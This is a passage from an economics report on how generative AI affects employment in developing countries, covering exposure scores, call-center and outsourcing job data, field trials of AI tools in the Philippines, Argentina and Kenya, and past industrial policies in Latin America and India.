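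The World Development Report allows for such progress with two scenarios. In the moderate one, 2.5 percent of the occupations not yet exposed become exposed each year, and the exposed share of employment in developing countries reaches 25 percent by 2035. In the advanced one, the rate is 10 percent a year, which leaves about a third of today's unexposed occupations still unexposed after ten years. Exposure in developing countries would then pass 50 percent of employment and include many manual jobs on farms and in factories. These rates are assumptions, so the scenarios show how much exposure depends on the pace of progress but not which pace is likely.

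Exposure scores also predict actual AI use poorly. In April 2025, internet users in high-income countries were 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as those in low-income countries, although exposure was only about three times as high. The scores omit the price of the software and the wages it would save, and employers have less reason to automate when wages are low. However, World Bank job-posting data since ChatGPT's release show demand falling most in exposed occupations with low complementarity, so the scores give some indication of where losses start.

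Generative AI exposure scores leave out physical machines, which caused most of the displacement in earlier episodes. A Brazilian cane cutter would have scored close to zero and still lost the job to a harvester. According to the ILO's *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), older indices of computerization and automation identified low-paid, repetitive work as exposed, while newer ones identify analytical and office work. The two kinds of index cover different technologies, and a country can face both technologies at once. The *Global Automation Atlas*, an online database of exposure measures, likewise criticizes earlier measures for each covering only one kind of technology, such as computers or robots.

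The estimates also leave out trade. Research for the World Development Report scored jobs linked to exports and found the lowest exposure in countries that specialize in farming or manufacturing, such as Ethiopia and Viet Nam. In Egypt, Ghana and Indonesia, such jobs were more open to augmentation than to replacement. But these scores still describe only the workers' own tasks, so they don't capture job losses that come through world prices, as in Rodrik's model, and a call center agent gets the same score whether the clients are local or foreign.

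## Hiring and employment data since 2022

Data on hiring and employment since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 give a first look at what employers did, which exposure scores don't measure. Most of the evidence from poorer countries concerns firms that serve clients abroad: call centers and back offices, known as business process outsourcing (BPO), and companies that write and maintain software.

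### Job postings in South Asia

For South Asia, the main evidence is in the World Bank's *South Asia Development Update* (2025). Its economists used 28 million online job advertisements from August 2020 to February 2025, which the data company Lightcast had collected. They compared occupations before and after ChatGPT's release by estimating

$$\ln y_{it} = \alpha + \beta\,(Post_t \times E_i) + \delta_i + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

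Here *y* is the number of postings for occupation *i* in month *t*, *Post* is 1 after November 2022 and 0 before, and *E* is the occupation's exposure score. The *δ* terms are constants for each occupation and each month, like those for countries and periods in Rodrik's regression. A negative *β* means that postings for more exposed occupations fell relative to those for less exposed ones after November 2022.

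| Comparison after ChatGPT's release | Relative change in postings |
|---|---|
| Call center agents and machine operators | −24% |
| Business services jobs and other jobs | −35% |
| Entry-level jobs as exposed as a software developer's and as an electrician's | −21% |
| More and less exposed jobs that require only secondary school | −24% |
| More and less exposed jobs that require a degree | no change |
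| More and less exposed senior jobs | no change |

The decline came from exposed occupations with low complementarity, such as software developers, accountants, proofreaders and call center agents. Postings for lawyers, teachers and architects kept pace with those for less exposed jobs.

The 24 percent figure for call center agents appears to come from applying the general estimate to the two occupations' scores, not from counting their job advertisements. Like the estimates from regional comparisons, it shows only a relative fall, so employers could still be advertising more call center jobs than before. Postings for the most exposed jobs with low complementarity grew by 41 percent on average, compared with 96 percent for the least exposed jobs.

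ChatGPT's release in late 2022 coincided with the end of the pandemic boom in technology hiring and with rising interest rates in rich countries, so the World Bank's assumption that the release was a shock unrelated to anything else in these labor markets may not hold. Software developers and call center agents depend on foreign clients far more than machine operators do, so they might have fallen behind even without ChatGPT. The timing also raises doubt, because postings dropped immediately, before most companies could have put a chatbot to work, although some managers may have stopped hiring in anticipation. The fall for accountants and proofreaders is better evidence for an effect of AI because it is harder to attribute to a technology slump.

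Almost all the advertisements were for jobs in cities, most were in India, and white-collar work was heavily overrepresented. Lightcast's coverage also changes over time. If it started collecting advertisements from a website for factory jobs, postings for machine operators would rise without more hiring, and the month terms would not correct for that.

### Why postings can fall while jobs grow

In the Philippines, job postings fell much further. *Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor?* (Bjurman Bergman and Wang, 2025), a World Bank case study that also uses Lightcast data, reports that by 2024 postings for call center clerks and for IT jobs had each fallen below half their late-2022 level, while postings for shop assistants had risen. Yet the outsourcing industry kept adding jobs.

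Job postings measure hiring, and call centers hire constantly because many agents leave. Suppose a call center has 1,000 agents and 300 quit every year.

| Change in the workforce over the year | People hired | Hiring compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 8% | 380 | |
| Grows 4% | 340 | −11% |
| Stays the same | 300 | −21% |
| Shrinks 5% | 250 | −34% |

If this company hired 24 percent fewer people, its workforce would go from growing 8 percent to shrinking about 1 percent, without any dismissals.

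But if hiring had halved, the company would have shrunk by 11 percent in a year. The Philippine industry grew, so either far fewer agents were quitting or job advertisements did not track hiring well. Late 2022 was also an unusually high starting point.

### Two counts of call center jobs

Global call center employment has fallen 5.3 percent from its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier, and the latest drop was the steepest. But in the Philippines, the industry association counted about 60,000 more contact center and back-office jobs in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

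The two organizations count different things. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, estimates headcounts worldwide, largely from the job histories people post online. Its estimates include rich countries, where the decline began. The association totals jobs in one country's outsourcing firms, so its count for this segment includes people who process invoices or payroll for foreign clients and don't take calls.

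Both figures can be right. Bjurman Bergman and Wang estimate that the Philippines has roughly 40 percent of the world's customer-service outsourcing workforce, which implies about 4 million workers worldwide. If that workforce shrank by 5.3 percent while the Philippines added 60,000 jobs, other countries would have lost about 270,000 of their 2.4 million jobs, or 11 percent. Revelio's count probably also includes in-house call centers, and with a larger total, the percentage loss elsewhere would be smaller. Some of the Philippine growth may even have come from companies in rich countries closing their own call centers and sending the remaining calls abroad.

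Data built on online profiles omit agents who never post a job history, and other agents update theirs late. The association promotes the industry, and its total may include people who currently have no work. Philippine law lets an employer put staff on "floating status" for up to six months, suspending their work without dismissing them. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports allegations that TTEC, an American call center company, did this to at least 1,500 agents. Dozens of its former employees say they lost their jobs after the telephone company Verizon ended a contract.

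### Where call center workers go next

Revelio Labs also followed people who left call centers in middle-income countries for other jobs. Half moved to other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 percent moved to technical support, customer success (helping business clients use a product) or software and data jobs, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Nearly four in ten went into other kinds of work. Better-paid office jobs were still growing in these countries, so the problem was that few former call center workers could get them.

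These shares probably make the outcome look better than it was. They cover only people who moved to another job, and someone who starts cooking for neighbors or driving a motorcycle taxi has little reason to update an online profile. The Brazilian tariff studies used census data to find such people, but no comparable data exist yet for call center agents.

Before ChatGPT's release, call center employment in middle-income countries grew in step with other office work. After the release, it stalled or declined while other office work kept growing. This makes a general slump in office hiring an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out causes specific to call centers, such as clients moving work to cheaper countries.

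### How clients abroad can cut the jobs

A call center can lose work to AI even if it uses none itself. Suppose an American insurer sends 100,000 calls a month to a firm in Manila, where each of 100 agents handles 1,000. The insurer then puts a chatbot on its website that resolves 30,000 of them. The Manila firm now needs 70 agents, or 84 if the remaining calls are more difficult and take 20 percent longer.

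In an industry survey that Bjurman Bergman and Wang cite, 8 percent of Philippine outsourcing firms reported job losses from adopting AI and 13 percent reported job gains. The survey asked about the firms' own adoption, so it would not capture jobs lost when a client, such as an insurer, starts using a chatbot and reduces its contract. The outsourcing firm may never learn the reason for the reduction.

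The payments company Klarna is a well-known example of a client automating its customer service. According to *A Key Moment for a Growing Sector* (2026), an article on outsourcing in Africa, Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in a month, the work of 700 full-time staff. That is about 150 conversations per person per working day, so most must have been short and simple. In 2025 Klarna's chief executive acknowledged that focusing too much on cost had lowered service quality, and the company resumed hiring people. The article takes this as a sign that customer service will still need people for unusual or sensitive cases. However, Klarna's reversal reflects the AI of 2024, and a company that resumes hiring may still need far fewer people than before.

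Clients also have reasons to automate slowly. Philippine firms told Bjurman Bergman and Wang that the biggest obstacles to automation were clients' old computer systems, poor data and doubts about the return on investment. A client may prefer to leave the calls with the outsourcing firm and demand a much lower price, knowing that software will do part of the work. Outsourcing firms that can write their own software may benefit, although their programmers may work in another country.

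According to Revelio Labs, the call center operator TP aims to save 150 to 170 million euros a year through AI and other cost cuts, and the chief executive of its competitor TaskUs has said that AI agents could lower customer support costs by 25 to 50 percent. Both companies have an interest in convincing investors that they will profit from AI.

In theory, AI could undo the pattern in which rich countries specialize in solving hard problems and poorer ones do routine office work. In *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work*, Ide and Talamas model two such regions, with AI agents that substitute perfectly for some human workers. Whether the pattern reverses depends on how AI develops, according to the Spanish business school IESE (2026). Software that handles only routine calls competes directly with call-center workers in Manila. More capable software might help those workers solve problems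 they now pass on to colleagues in the United States, but it could also take over their calls altogether.

### The lowered Philippine target

In 2022 the Philippine association set a target of 2.5 million outsourcing jobs by 2028. In July 2026 it cut the target to between 1.85 and 2.14 million, the low end of which would be slightly below the 1.89 million jobs of 2025. Ammachchi gives the original target, and Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026) gives the revenue for each new figure. The last column is revenue divided by jobs.

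| | Revenue, billions of dollars | Jobs, millions | Revenue per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual, 2025 | 40.3 | 1.89 | $21,300 |
| Original target for 2028 | 59.0 | 2.50 | $23,600 |
| New target, faster growth | 50.5 | 2.14 | $23,600 |
| New target, slower growth | 43.3 | 1.85 | $23,400 |

Revenue per job in 2028 is almost the same in all three targets, so the association cut its jobs target because it expects to sell less. Its estimate of how many workers a given amount of revenue requires has hardly changed. AI could still be part of the cause, since clients who automate buy less. If the price of a call falls, each agent could also be handling many more calls without bringing in more revenue.

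The original target was too optimistic, which explains much of the cut. The economist J.C. Punongbayan calculates in The Straits Times that it would have required jobs to grow 9.6 percent a year from 2025, whereas they grew 3.7 percent that year. Job growth and revenue growth were already slowing together. According to Ammachchi, revenue grew 9.2 percent and employment 8.2 percent in 2023, compared with around 5 and 4 percent in 2025. Ammachchi calls this growth without jobs, but a clear gap appears only in the forecast for 2026, with revenue up 5.3 percent and employment up 3.6 percent.

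American policy could also reduce hiring. Nearly three quarters of the industry's contact center clients are in the United States, where Congress is considering a Keep Call Centers in America bill and the telecommunications regulator has proposed measures to bring calls back. Punongbayan suggests that clients may postpone expansion in the Philippines before any rule takes effect. The resulting slowdown in hiring could look the same as automation in the jobs data.

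### Indian software, Jamaica and Africa

India's technology exports have kept growing quickly while hiring has slowed, so a collapse in foreign demand cannot fully explain the slowdown. *Jobs, AI, and Trade*, a World Bank presentation (Ohnsorge 2026), describes the slowdown as job losses for younger workers with upper-middle skills. However, the underlying data are job advertisements, which show less hiring, not dismissals.

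The World Bank found that postings for entry-level jobs fell behind where exposure to AI was high, but postings that required a degree did not. Indian software companies recruit mostly graduates, and because the World Bank estimated the effects of experience and education separately, its results don't show whether postings for new graduates in software fell behind.

Overexpansion is a serious rival explanation. Indian IT companies hired huge numbers of people in 2021 and 2022, when clients were moving their business online. A company with idle programmers can increase its exports for a year or two without hiring. AI would also make this possible, and should do so for longer. The World Bank also cites research by Copestake and colleagues, which found that Indian firms with many employees in exposed occupations had cut hiring as earlier kinds of AI became available. Proposed American limits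 on offshoring matter less for this evidence because the job-postings data end in early 2025.

Jamaica has lost the largest share of its outsourcing jobs. Employment rose from 12,500 in 2012 to about 60,000 after the pandemic, and has since fallen by about 20,000. In *How Jamaica Plans to Win Back 10K BPO Jobs*, Sharma (2026) interviewed Yoni Epstein, who heads both the industry association and the country's largest local call center company. Epstein blamed rising costs, a currency that falls more slowly than it used to, concerns about security and productivity, weak marketing and the loss of seasonal online-shopping work to cheaper countries. AI appears in the interview as something Jamaican firms should adopt, not as the cause of the losses. Call center managers may not know which calls their clients have automated, but this evidence suggests that most of the work moved elsewhere.

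Epstein also estimates that regaining 10,000 jobs would add a billion dollars to the economy, or $100,000 per job. If these are American dollars, that is nearly five times what an outsourcing job in the Philippines brings in. The estimate is too high unless it covers several years or includes a very large amount of spending elsewhere.

African governments hope to win some of the work that Jamaica and others lose. The continent has about 1.2 million outsourcing jobs, and Bjurman Bergman and Wang cite forecasts that it could add up to 1.5 million more in five years. That would take growth of about 18 percent a year, twice the Philippines' rate in 2023. Even 1.5 million new jobs would be less than 1 percent of the 168 million extra jobs that sub-Saharan Africa alone needs by 2035.

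AI could help Africa compete for call center jobs while reducing their number. Software can now change a speaker's accent during a call, which weakens one of the Philippines' main advantages and could open the market to cheaper competitors. But new entrants usually begin with simple work, and some Philippine firms expect software to take over up to half of simple tasks, such as password resets, within three years. Those firms already accept only about 15 percent of applicants. If the remaining calls need more skill, they will accept an even smaller share, and so would new call centers in Accra or Nairobi.

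### Who uses AI in poorer countries

Little of this depends on how widely people in a country use AI. The World Bank blog post *From predictions to practice* describes the spread of AI as well underway in high-income countries, beginning in middle-income ones and barely started in low-income ones.

The International Monetary Fund working paper *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) measures how widely the benefits of AI spread among occupations. It uses five rounds of data, from January 2025 to February 2026, on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Its concentration index is close to 1 in developing economies, meaning that a small group of professionals generates nearly all the value of AI use. In high-income countries the index averages 0.4 to 0.5 and is falling in many of them.

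Data from a single company's assistant may exaggerate the contrast, because students and shopkeepers in poorer countries may use other chatbots. The researchers also estimate that AI saves hours that would have cost 2.7 trillion dollars a year in wages, or 3.4 percent of GDP. The estimate does not show whether employers used those hours to produce more or to employ fewer people.

Fan and Nguyen find that AI use broadens more slowly in countries without English as an official language. English is an official language in India and the Philippines, which helped both countries win call center contracts. In March 2024, internet users in the Philippines visited ChatGPT nearly four times as often as the world average. Workers there may therefore learn to use AI sooner than those in most poor countries, but their language skills also expose them to automation, since chatbots work especially well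 in English.

### How much these industries matter

The outsourcing and IT industries are small employers. The shares for Jamaica, India and Africa in the table are rough calculations from total employment.

| | Outsourcing and IT services jobs | Share of all jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines, 2024 | 1.8 million | 3.7% |
| Jamaica, 2026 | 40,000 | about 3% |
| India | over 5 million | about 1% |
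| Africa | 1.2 million | about 0.25% |

If Philippine contact centers lost 5.3 percent of their jobs, matching the global decline, about 90,000 people would be out of work. That is less than 0.2 percent of the country's workers, too few to stand out in national statistics. The industry's revenue, however, equals roughly 8 percent of GDP, and women hold 54 percent of its jobs.

Agents' pay also supports people who have never worked for a foreign client. Suppose a call center has 1,000 agents who work nights to serve customers in the United States. Each spends 60 dollars a month at the food stalls outside, and one in ten pays a domestic worker 120 dollars a month to look after the children. The stallholders keep 40 cents of each dollar they take in, so the agents' spending provides 120 stallholders with 200 dollars a month each.

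The company then cuts 100 agents. Each stallholder's income falls by 10 percent, to 180 dollars, but all 120 still have work. Ten of the 100 domestic workers lose their jobs, because a household cannot employ a fraction of a worker. If those ten start selling food too, 130 people share the stalls' income and each earns about 166 dollars.

A hiring freeze hurts the stalls less than layoffs would, because existing agents keep buying lunch, but it ends the growth in customers that new stallholders were counting on. Export figures can be misleading. In the slower of the association's two scenarios, revenue rises by 3 billion dollars while employment falls by 40,000. Bjurman Bergman and Wang warn that if software replaces agents and global companies develop and host it abroad, a smaller share of the industry's revenue will stay in the Philippines.

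## Trials of AI tools with workers and small firms

Job advertisements and headcounts reflect AI, interest rates, American policy and everything else that affected employers after 2022. In a randomized trial, researchers choose by lottery who gets an AI tool, so any later difference between those who got it and those who didn't comes from the tool or from chance. A staggered rollout, in which a company gives the tool to different workers on different dates, can isolate the tool's effect almost as well.

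### Customer-support agents

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied the best-known rollout, at an American company that sells business software. They followed 5,172 agents who answered customers' technical questions by chat. Of the agents, 89 percent worked outside the United States, mostly in the Philippines. An AI assistant built on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, suggested replies that agents could edit or ignore. The assistant's developer had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents.

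The company introduced the assistant mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. Only two trainers taught the sessions, so agents joined over several months. Managers sent members of the same team to different sessions to keep the service running. The economists compared the change in each agent's output with the change among agents who did not have the tool at the time. Agents who got the assistant had resolved 2.0 problems an hour before they had it, against 1.7 for those who never got it, so simply comparing the two groups would have overstated the effect.

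The revised version of the study reports that the assistant raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15 percent on average, and by 36 percent for the least skilled fifth of agents. The most skilled fifth did not get faster overall, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience. Some of the gain came from learning. When the software crashed, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, although crashes were rare and may have coincided with easier questions.

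*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar split in an experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. With an AI assistant, customer-service agents in the weakest fifth responded about 12 percent faster, while those in the strongest fifth became about 9 percent slower. Customers of the strongest agents were also more likely to come back within ten minutes, a sign that the first answer had not solved the problem.

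These results are good news for novices who already have a job. Managers at the software company said bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of a typical agent's pay, so faster agents could have earned more, or the company could have raised its targets. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on pay or hiring, so they could not tell which happened.

### When higher output per agent creates jobs

If a call center's agents resolve 15 percent more problems, it needs 13 percent fewer agents for the same work. It keeps them all only if customers bring it 15 percent more work. Whether they do depends on how far the price falls and on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. At an elasticity of 2, a price cut of 1 percent raises sales by about 2 percent.

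If the company passes its whole saving on to customers, the change in the number of agents is

$$\frac{N_1}{N_0} = \frac{P^{-\varepsilon}}{1+g}, \qquad P = 1 - s + \frac{s}{1+g}$$

Here *g* is the gain in output per agent, *s* is the share of costs that goes to agents, *P* is the new price as a fraction of the old one, and *ε* is the elasticity of demand. The table uses a gain of 15 percent.

| Elasticity of demand | Change in agents if they are the only cost | Change in agents if they are 60% of costs |
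|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13% | −13% |
| 0.5 | −7% | −9% |
| 1 | 0 | −6% |
| 1.5 | +7% | −2% |
| 2 | +15% | +2% |

When agents are the only cost, jobs grow if the elasticity of demand is above 1. When agents are 60 percent of costs, a gain in their output lowers the price by less, so jobs grow only if the elasticity is above about 1.7. If the company keeps the saving as profit, the price does not fall and the first row applies at any elasticity.

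The relevant elasticity of demand also depends on how many firms have the tool. One Manila call center that cuts its price can take contracts from its rivals, so it may face very elastic demand and hire. Once every call center has the same assistant, extra work has to come from clients sending more questions to human agents than before. A payroll software company's customers will not ask many more questions about passwords just because answering them costs less. A firm may therefore grow after adopting AI while the industry as a whole loses jobs.

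The industry could shed those jobs without layoffs by not replacing people who leave. At the 60 percent annual turnover that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, a company could reduce its staff by 13 percent in under three months this way.

### AI and schooling in Argentina

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 through survey companies. Studies inside call centers, by contrast, compare people who have all passed the same hiring selection. The less educated group had finished high school and at most part of a degree. The more educated group had completed more than half of a degree, and most had finished one.

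Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or an appliance store. They had to work out the cause from a short report with a graph and a table, and reply with a solution. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and already had the report. The best replies earned gift cards worth about 18 dollars.

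| Average score, in standard deviations | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 |
| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.14 |

The AI assistant closed about three quarters of the gap between less and more educated participants. Less educated participants with the assistant scored more than twice as far above the baseline as more educated participants without it. The researchers then asked everyone about the problem again, without the assistant. Less educated participants who had used it did slightly better than those who had not, so it had not stopped them from understanding the task. They still trailed the more educated group by 0.20 standard deviations.

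Another AI model graded the replies, and it may have given higher grades to text that AI had helped to write. Two economics students graded a tenth of the replies by hand, without knowing who had used AI, and largely agreed with the model's grades. About 13 percent of the people without the assistant probably used AI anyway, which would make the measured gains too small.

The participants were far from typical informal workers. All had a high school diploma and a computer, and about a third of those who qualified did not finish the experiment.

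### Business advice in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested AI on work closer to what most people in poor countries do. They recruited 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, from poultry farms to fast-food stalls, through Facebook advertisements. Half got a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp that answered business questions with three to five suggestions. The other half got business guides, which almost nobody used. The researchers surveyed everyone four times over two months and combined their reported sales and profits into one index.

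The assistant had no detectable effect on average, though the estimates don't rule out a modest gain. Results differed between owners who had been doing well before the trial and those who had not. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the later journal version, reports a loss of nearly 10 percent for the weaker half and a gain of over 15 percent for the stronger half. The evidence for a difference between the two halves is stronger than the evidence for either figure alone.

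The weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but the weaker ones tended to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and advertising more, while the stronger ones picked ideas that suited their business. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article by the researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes a car-wash owner who began selling cold sodas to waiting customers and another owner who found a way to keep working through power cuts.

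A price cut could reduce a stall's profit. Suppose a stall sells 100 meals at 10 shillings each, and the ingredients cost 8 shillings per meal. It makes 200 shillings. If the owner lowers the price to 9.50, each meal earns 1.50, and the stall has to sell about 133 meals to make the same profit. It is unlikely to attract that many more customers if the next stall can cut its price too.

### Why the two trials disagree

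The Argentine task came with all the information needed to solve it, and the assistant had that information too. It could write a reply that deserved a good score with little further work, so it replaced a scarce skill. In Kenya, the assistant didn't know what rent an owner paid, what the neighbors charged or which customers might come back. The owner had to supply that knowledge and choose among about two dozen suggestions during the trial, which itself required a scarce skill.

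Cruces and colleagues compared people by schooling, while Otis and colleagues compared Kenyan businesses by earlier sales and profits. The typical owner in the Kenyan trial was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. The Kenyan result therefore does not show that AI widens the gap between people with more and less schooling.

Better software might explain some of the difference, since the Argentine experiment took place two years later with a newer model. But a newer model would still lack information about the street where the owner trades unless someone described it. The researchers suggest giving the software a business's accounts and adding warnings about moves that destroy profit margins.

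The Kenyan trial is probably the better guide to how AI tools would affect people who have lost a formal job. A dismissed clerk who opens a food stall has to decide what to sell and at what price, with little experience of either. In the trial, the advice hurt weak performers. A former clerk who finds office work again might benefit more, as the Argentine participants did.

### AI voices that interview job applicants

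In the Philippines, an AI voice agent took over a whole task, interviewing applicants, from recruiters, while the tools in the trials above assisted people. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that hires entry-level customer-service staff for large American and European clients. Software randomly assigned applicants to be interviewed by a person, to be interviewed by the AI, or to choose between the two. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview and decided whom to hire.

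Recruiters made offers to 9.7 percent of applicants assigned an AI interviewer and 8.7 percent of those assigned a person. Applicants in the AI group were also 17 percent more likely to be in the job a month later. Most recruiters had expected the AI to conduct worse interviews, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*. When applicants could choose, 78 percent picked the AI, partly because it was available at any hour. The AI covered more of the required topics and asked its questions more consistently. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel report that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

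To make 1,000 offers, the company would need about 11,500 applicants with human interviewers and about 10,300 with AI. If clients want a fixed number of agents, AI interviews let the company stop recruiting sooner but don't create jobs. Employment would increase only if positions had been empty because recruiters were overlooking suitable people.

The trial also tests the idea that low wages protect workers from automation. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that an interview by a person costs $2.48 in a low-wage country and $6.37 in a high-wage one, while an AI interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03. They add a setup cost of $10,000 for the AI system.

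| Interviews needed before AI is cheaper | AI at $1.30 | AI at $2.06 | AI at $3.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-wage country | 8,475 | 23,810 | never |
| High-wage country | 1,972 | 2,320 | 2,994 |

Low wages slow automation, but a recruitment firm that holds 5,000 interviews a month would recover the cost of the cheapest software in under two months, while a small employer might never recover it. These figures are rough estimates, not the company's accounts, and they appear to leave out the time recruiters spend reviewing AI interviews. Those reviews took longer, so successful applicants started work after a median of 22 days instead of 19.

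*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of such systems, cautions that the trial covers one provider, one labor market and one type of job. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company after the study ended.

### The case for "small AI"

The World Bank argues in its 2026 report that poorer countries can gain from AI without building advanced models of their own. It recommends "small AI", meaning cheap tools that work over text messages, voice calls or basic phones, even where electricity and internet access are unreliable. Countries would first adopt existing tools, then adapt them to local languages and conditions. Only a few would advance the technology themselves. The World Bank expects developing countries to benefit most from adapting tools, because a tool built for rich countries may give advice that does not fit local conditions.

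The Kenyan assistant was already largely adapted to the country. It ran on a phone app that nearly 90 percent of Kenyans use, and its instructions steered it toward suggestions such as a *chama*, an informal savings group, rather than venture capital. It still didn't raise average profits. Adapting a tool to a country helps, but owners also need advice that fits their own shop.

The World Bank says that the gains visible so far are mostly in public services and come from predictive AI, such as weather forecasts for farmers and medical screening. These tools require less judgment from their users. A forecast of when the rains will start gives a farmer one clear thing to act on, and a farmer who plants at the right time takes no customers from a neighbor. But if the whole district harvests more and sells it in the same local market, the price falls and buyers receive part of the gain.

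Most informal workers need tools they can use without much reading. *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana, 2026) is a registered trial in Tanzania that compares a spoken AI assistant with a fixed course of voice lessons. It involves 1,200 small-business owners, according to IPA, a research organization and partner in the trial, and is meant to measure their borrowing and business skills after six months. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson et al., 2026) is designed to test whether an AI mentor can help business owners in Kampala understand their customers and sell more.

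Other researchers are using AI to tell shopkeepers what to stock. *Misperceptions and product choice* (Bai et al., 2025) grouped 2,000 shops in Lusaka, Zambia, by their inventories and identified a product in each group that only some of the shops sold. Such advice draws on what similar shops nearby sell, information the Kenyan assistant had no access to.

People may also value an AI assistant for reasons unrelated to income. *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* describes a chatbot that the charity GiveDirectly offered to 832 cash-grant recipients in rural Rwanda. They sent 21,000 messages in about six months, or roughly one a week each. They asked about the cash program and for business advice, and soon also about matters such as family conflicts. The messages show that very poor people will use such a tool, but not whether it raised their earnings.

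### Sales taken from competitors

Some of the largest gains for small sellers come from online shopping. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports randomized experiments with millions of shoppers and products on an international retail platform. AI raised sales without more returns or worse ratings, and smaller and newer sellers gained most, according to Columbia Business School. Some of these shoppers may otherwise have bought from market stalls, and the experiments do not measure the stalls' lost sales.

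The same problem affects any trial with shops. Suppose ten shops in a town sell 100 items a day each. Five get an AI assistant, and each of them wins 10 sales a day from a shop without one. The shops with AI now sell 110 items and the others 90. A comparison within the town shows a gain of 22 percent, although total sales have not changed. Comparing the five with shops in another town gives 10 percent, which is right for the five owners but wrong for the town. The Kenyan participants lived all over the country, so few of them can have competed with each other. But the stronger owners' gains may still have come from neighbors who were not in the trial, especially in rural Kenya, where many sellers sit idle for lack of customers.

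None of these trials lasted long enough for rivals to respond or wages to change. The Argentine experiment took participants 21 minutes on average, the researchers in Kenya followed businesses for two months, and the main measure of success in the interview trial was staying in the job for one month. Hanney, in *There is no randomising a technological revolution*, expects many trials to yield useful but narrow lessons about tools that are out of date by the time the results appear, while larger questions about AI and development go unanswered.

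Researchers could answer one of those questions with a different design, giving an AI tool to most shops in some towns and very few in others, then comparing the towns' total sales, prices and number of people at work.

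## Policies meant to create factory and formal jobs

If AI tools mostly help small businesses take sales from each other, people who lose their jobs still need an employer who is hiring. Governments in Latin America, South Asia and Africa have spent decades trying to create such employers by blocking imports, protecting small firms, building industrial parks and paying companies to hire, with very different results.

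### Import substitution in Latin America

From the 1930s to the 1980s, and most deliberately after the Second World War, Latin American governments tried to replace imported manufactured goods with domestic ones, a policy known as import substitution. They used high tariffs, import bans and cheap credit for industry. Many also kept their currencies overvalued, which made imported machinery cheap for favored firms.

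Cheap machinery gave factory owners a reason to hire fewer people. Suppose a machine costs 10,000 dollars, lasts ten years and replaces one worker who earns 12,000 pesos a year. At a market rate of 15 pesos to the dollar, the machine costs 15,000 pesos a year, so the owner keeps the worker. If the central bank sells the owner dollars at 10 pesos, the machine costs 10,000 pesos a year, so the owner buys it and lays off the worker.

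Brazil, Mexico and Argentina built large industries, and many of their workers had contracts and pensions. But the protected factories sold mainly at home, where few households could afford a car or a refrigerator. Manufacturing's share of jobs in Latin America was already falling relative to incomes in the 1970s, when most of the region's markets were still closed to imports. Labor-saving machines probably explain part of the decline.

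Most of the cost of these policies never appeared in a budget. Consumers paid higher prices, and the exchange rate reduced what farmers earned from exports. Workers also bore some of the cost when protection ended, as in Brazil.

### India's reserved products

India tried to create jobs by protecting small firms from large ones. In 1967 the government reserved 47 manufactured products for small producers, hoping labor-intensive workshops would absorb surplus labor. By 1996 the list had more than 1,000 products, including bricks, bolts and shopping bags. From 1999, a small producer could own at most 10 million rupees' worth of plant and machinery. Larger firms already making a reserved product could continue but not expand, and new ones had to export most of their output.

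The government began taking products off the list in 1997 and removed the last ones in 2015. *In With the Big, Out With the Small* (Martin, Nataraj and Harrison, 2017) uses the different removal dates to measure the effects on registered factories between 2000 and 2007.

| Effect of taking a product off the list | Employment | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Already made it, below the ceiling | −6% | −6% |
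| Already made it, above the ceiling | +4% | +5% |
| New to the product, below the ceiling | no clear change | +27% |
| New to the product, above the ceiling | +13% | +17% |

The smallest and oldest factories shrank most, but small newcomers greatly increased their output, perhaps because the old rule had kept firms from growing and so discouraged them from entering the market.

Martin and colleagues then compared districts by how many of their jobs had been in reserved products. The average change in exposure was associated with a 6 percent increase in registered factory employment. They found no sign that this pushed people into unregistered workshops. The reform cost the government almost nothing, but owners and workers in the shrinking workshops lost out.

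The national gain may be smaller, since some factories probably grew by taking customers from factories in other districts. The factories in the sample employed about 5.2 million people in 2000, so even if the 6 percent gain held nationally, it would add only around 300,000 jobs in a country with hundreds of millions of workers.

### The dispute over Indian labor law

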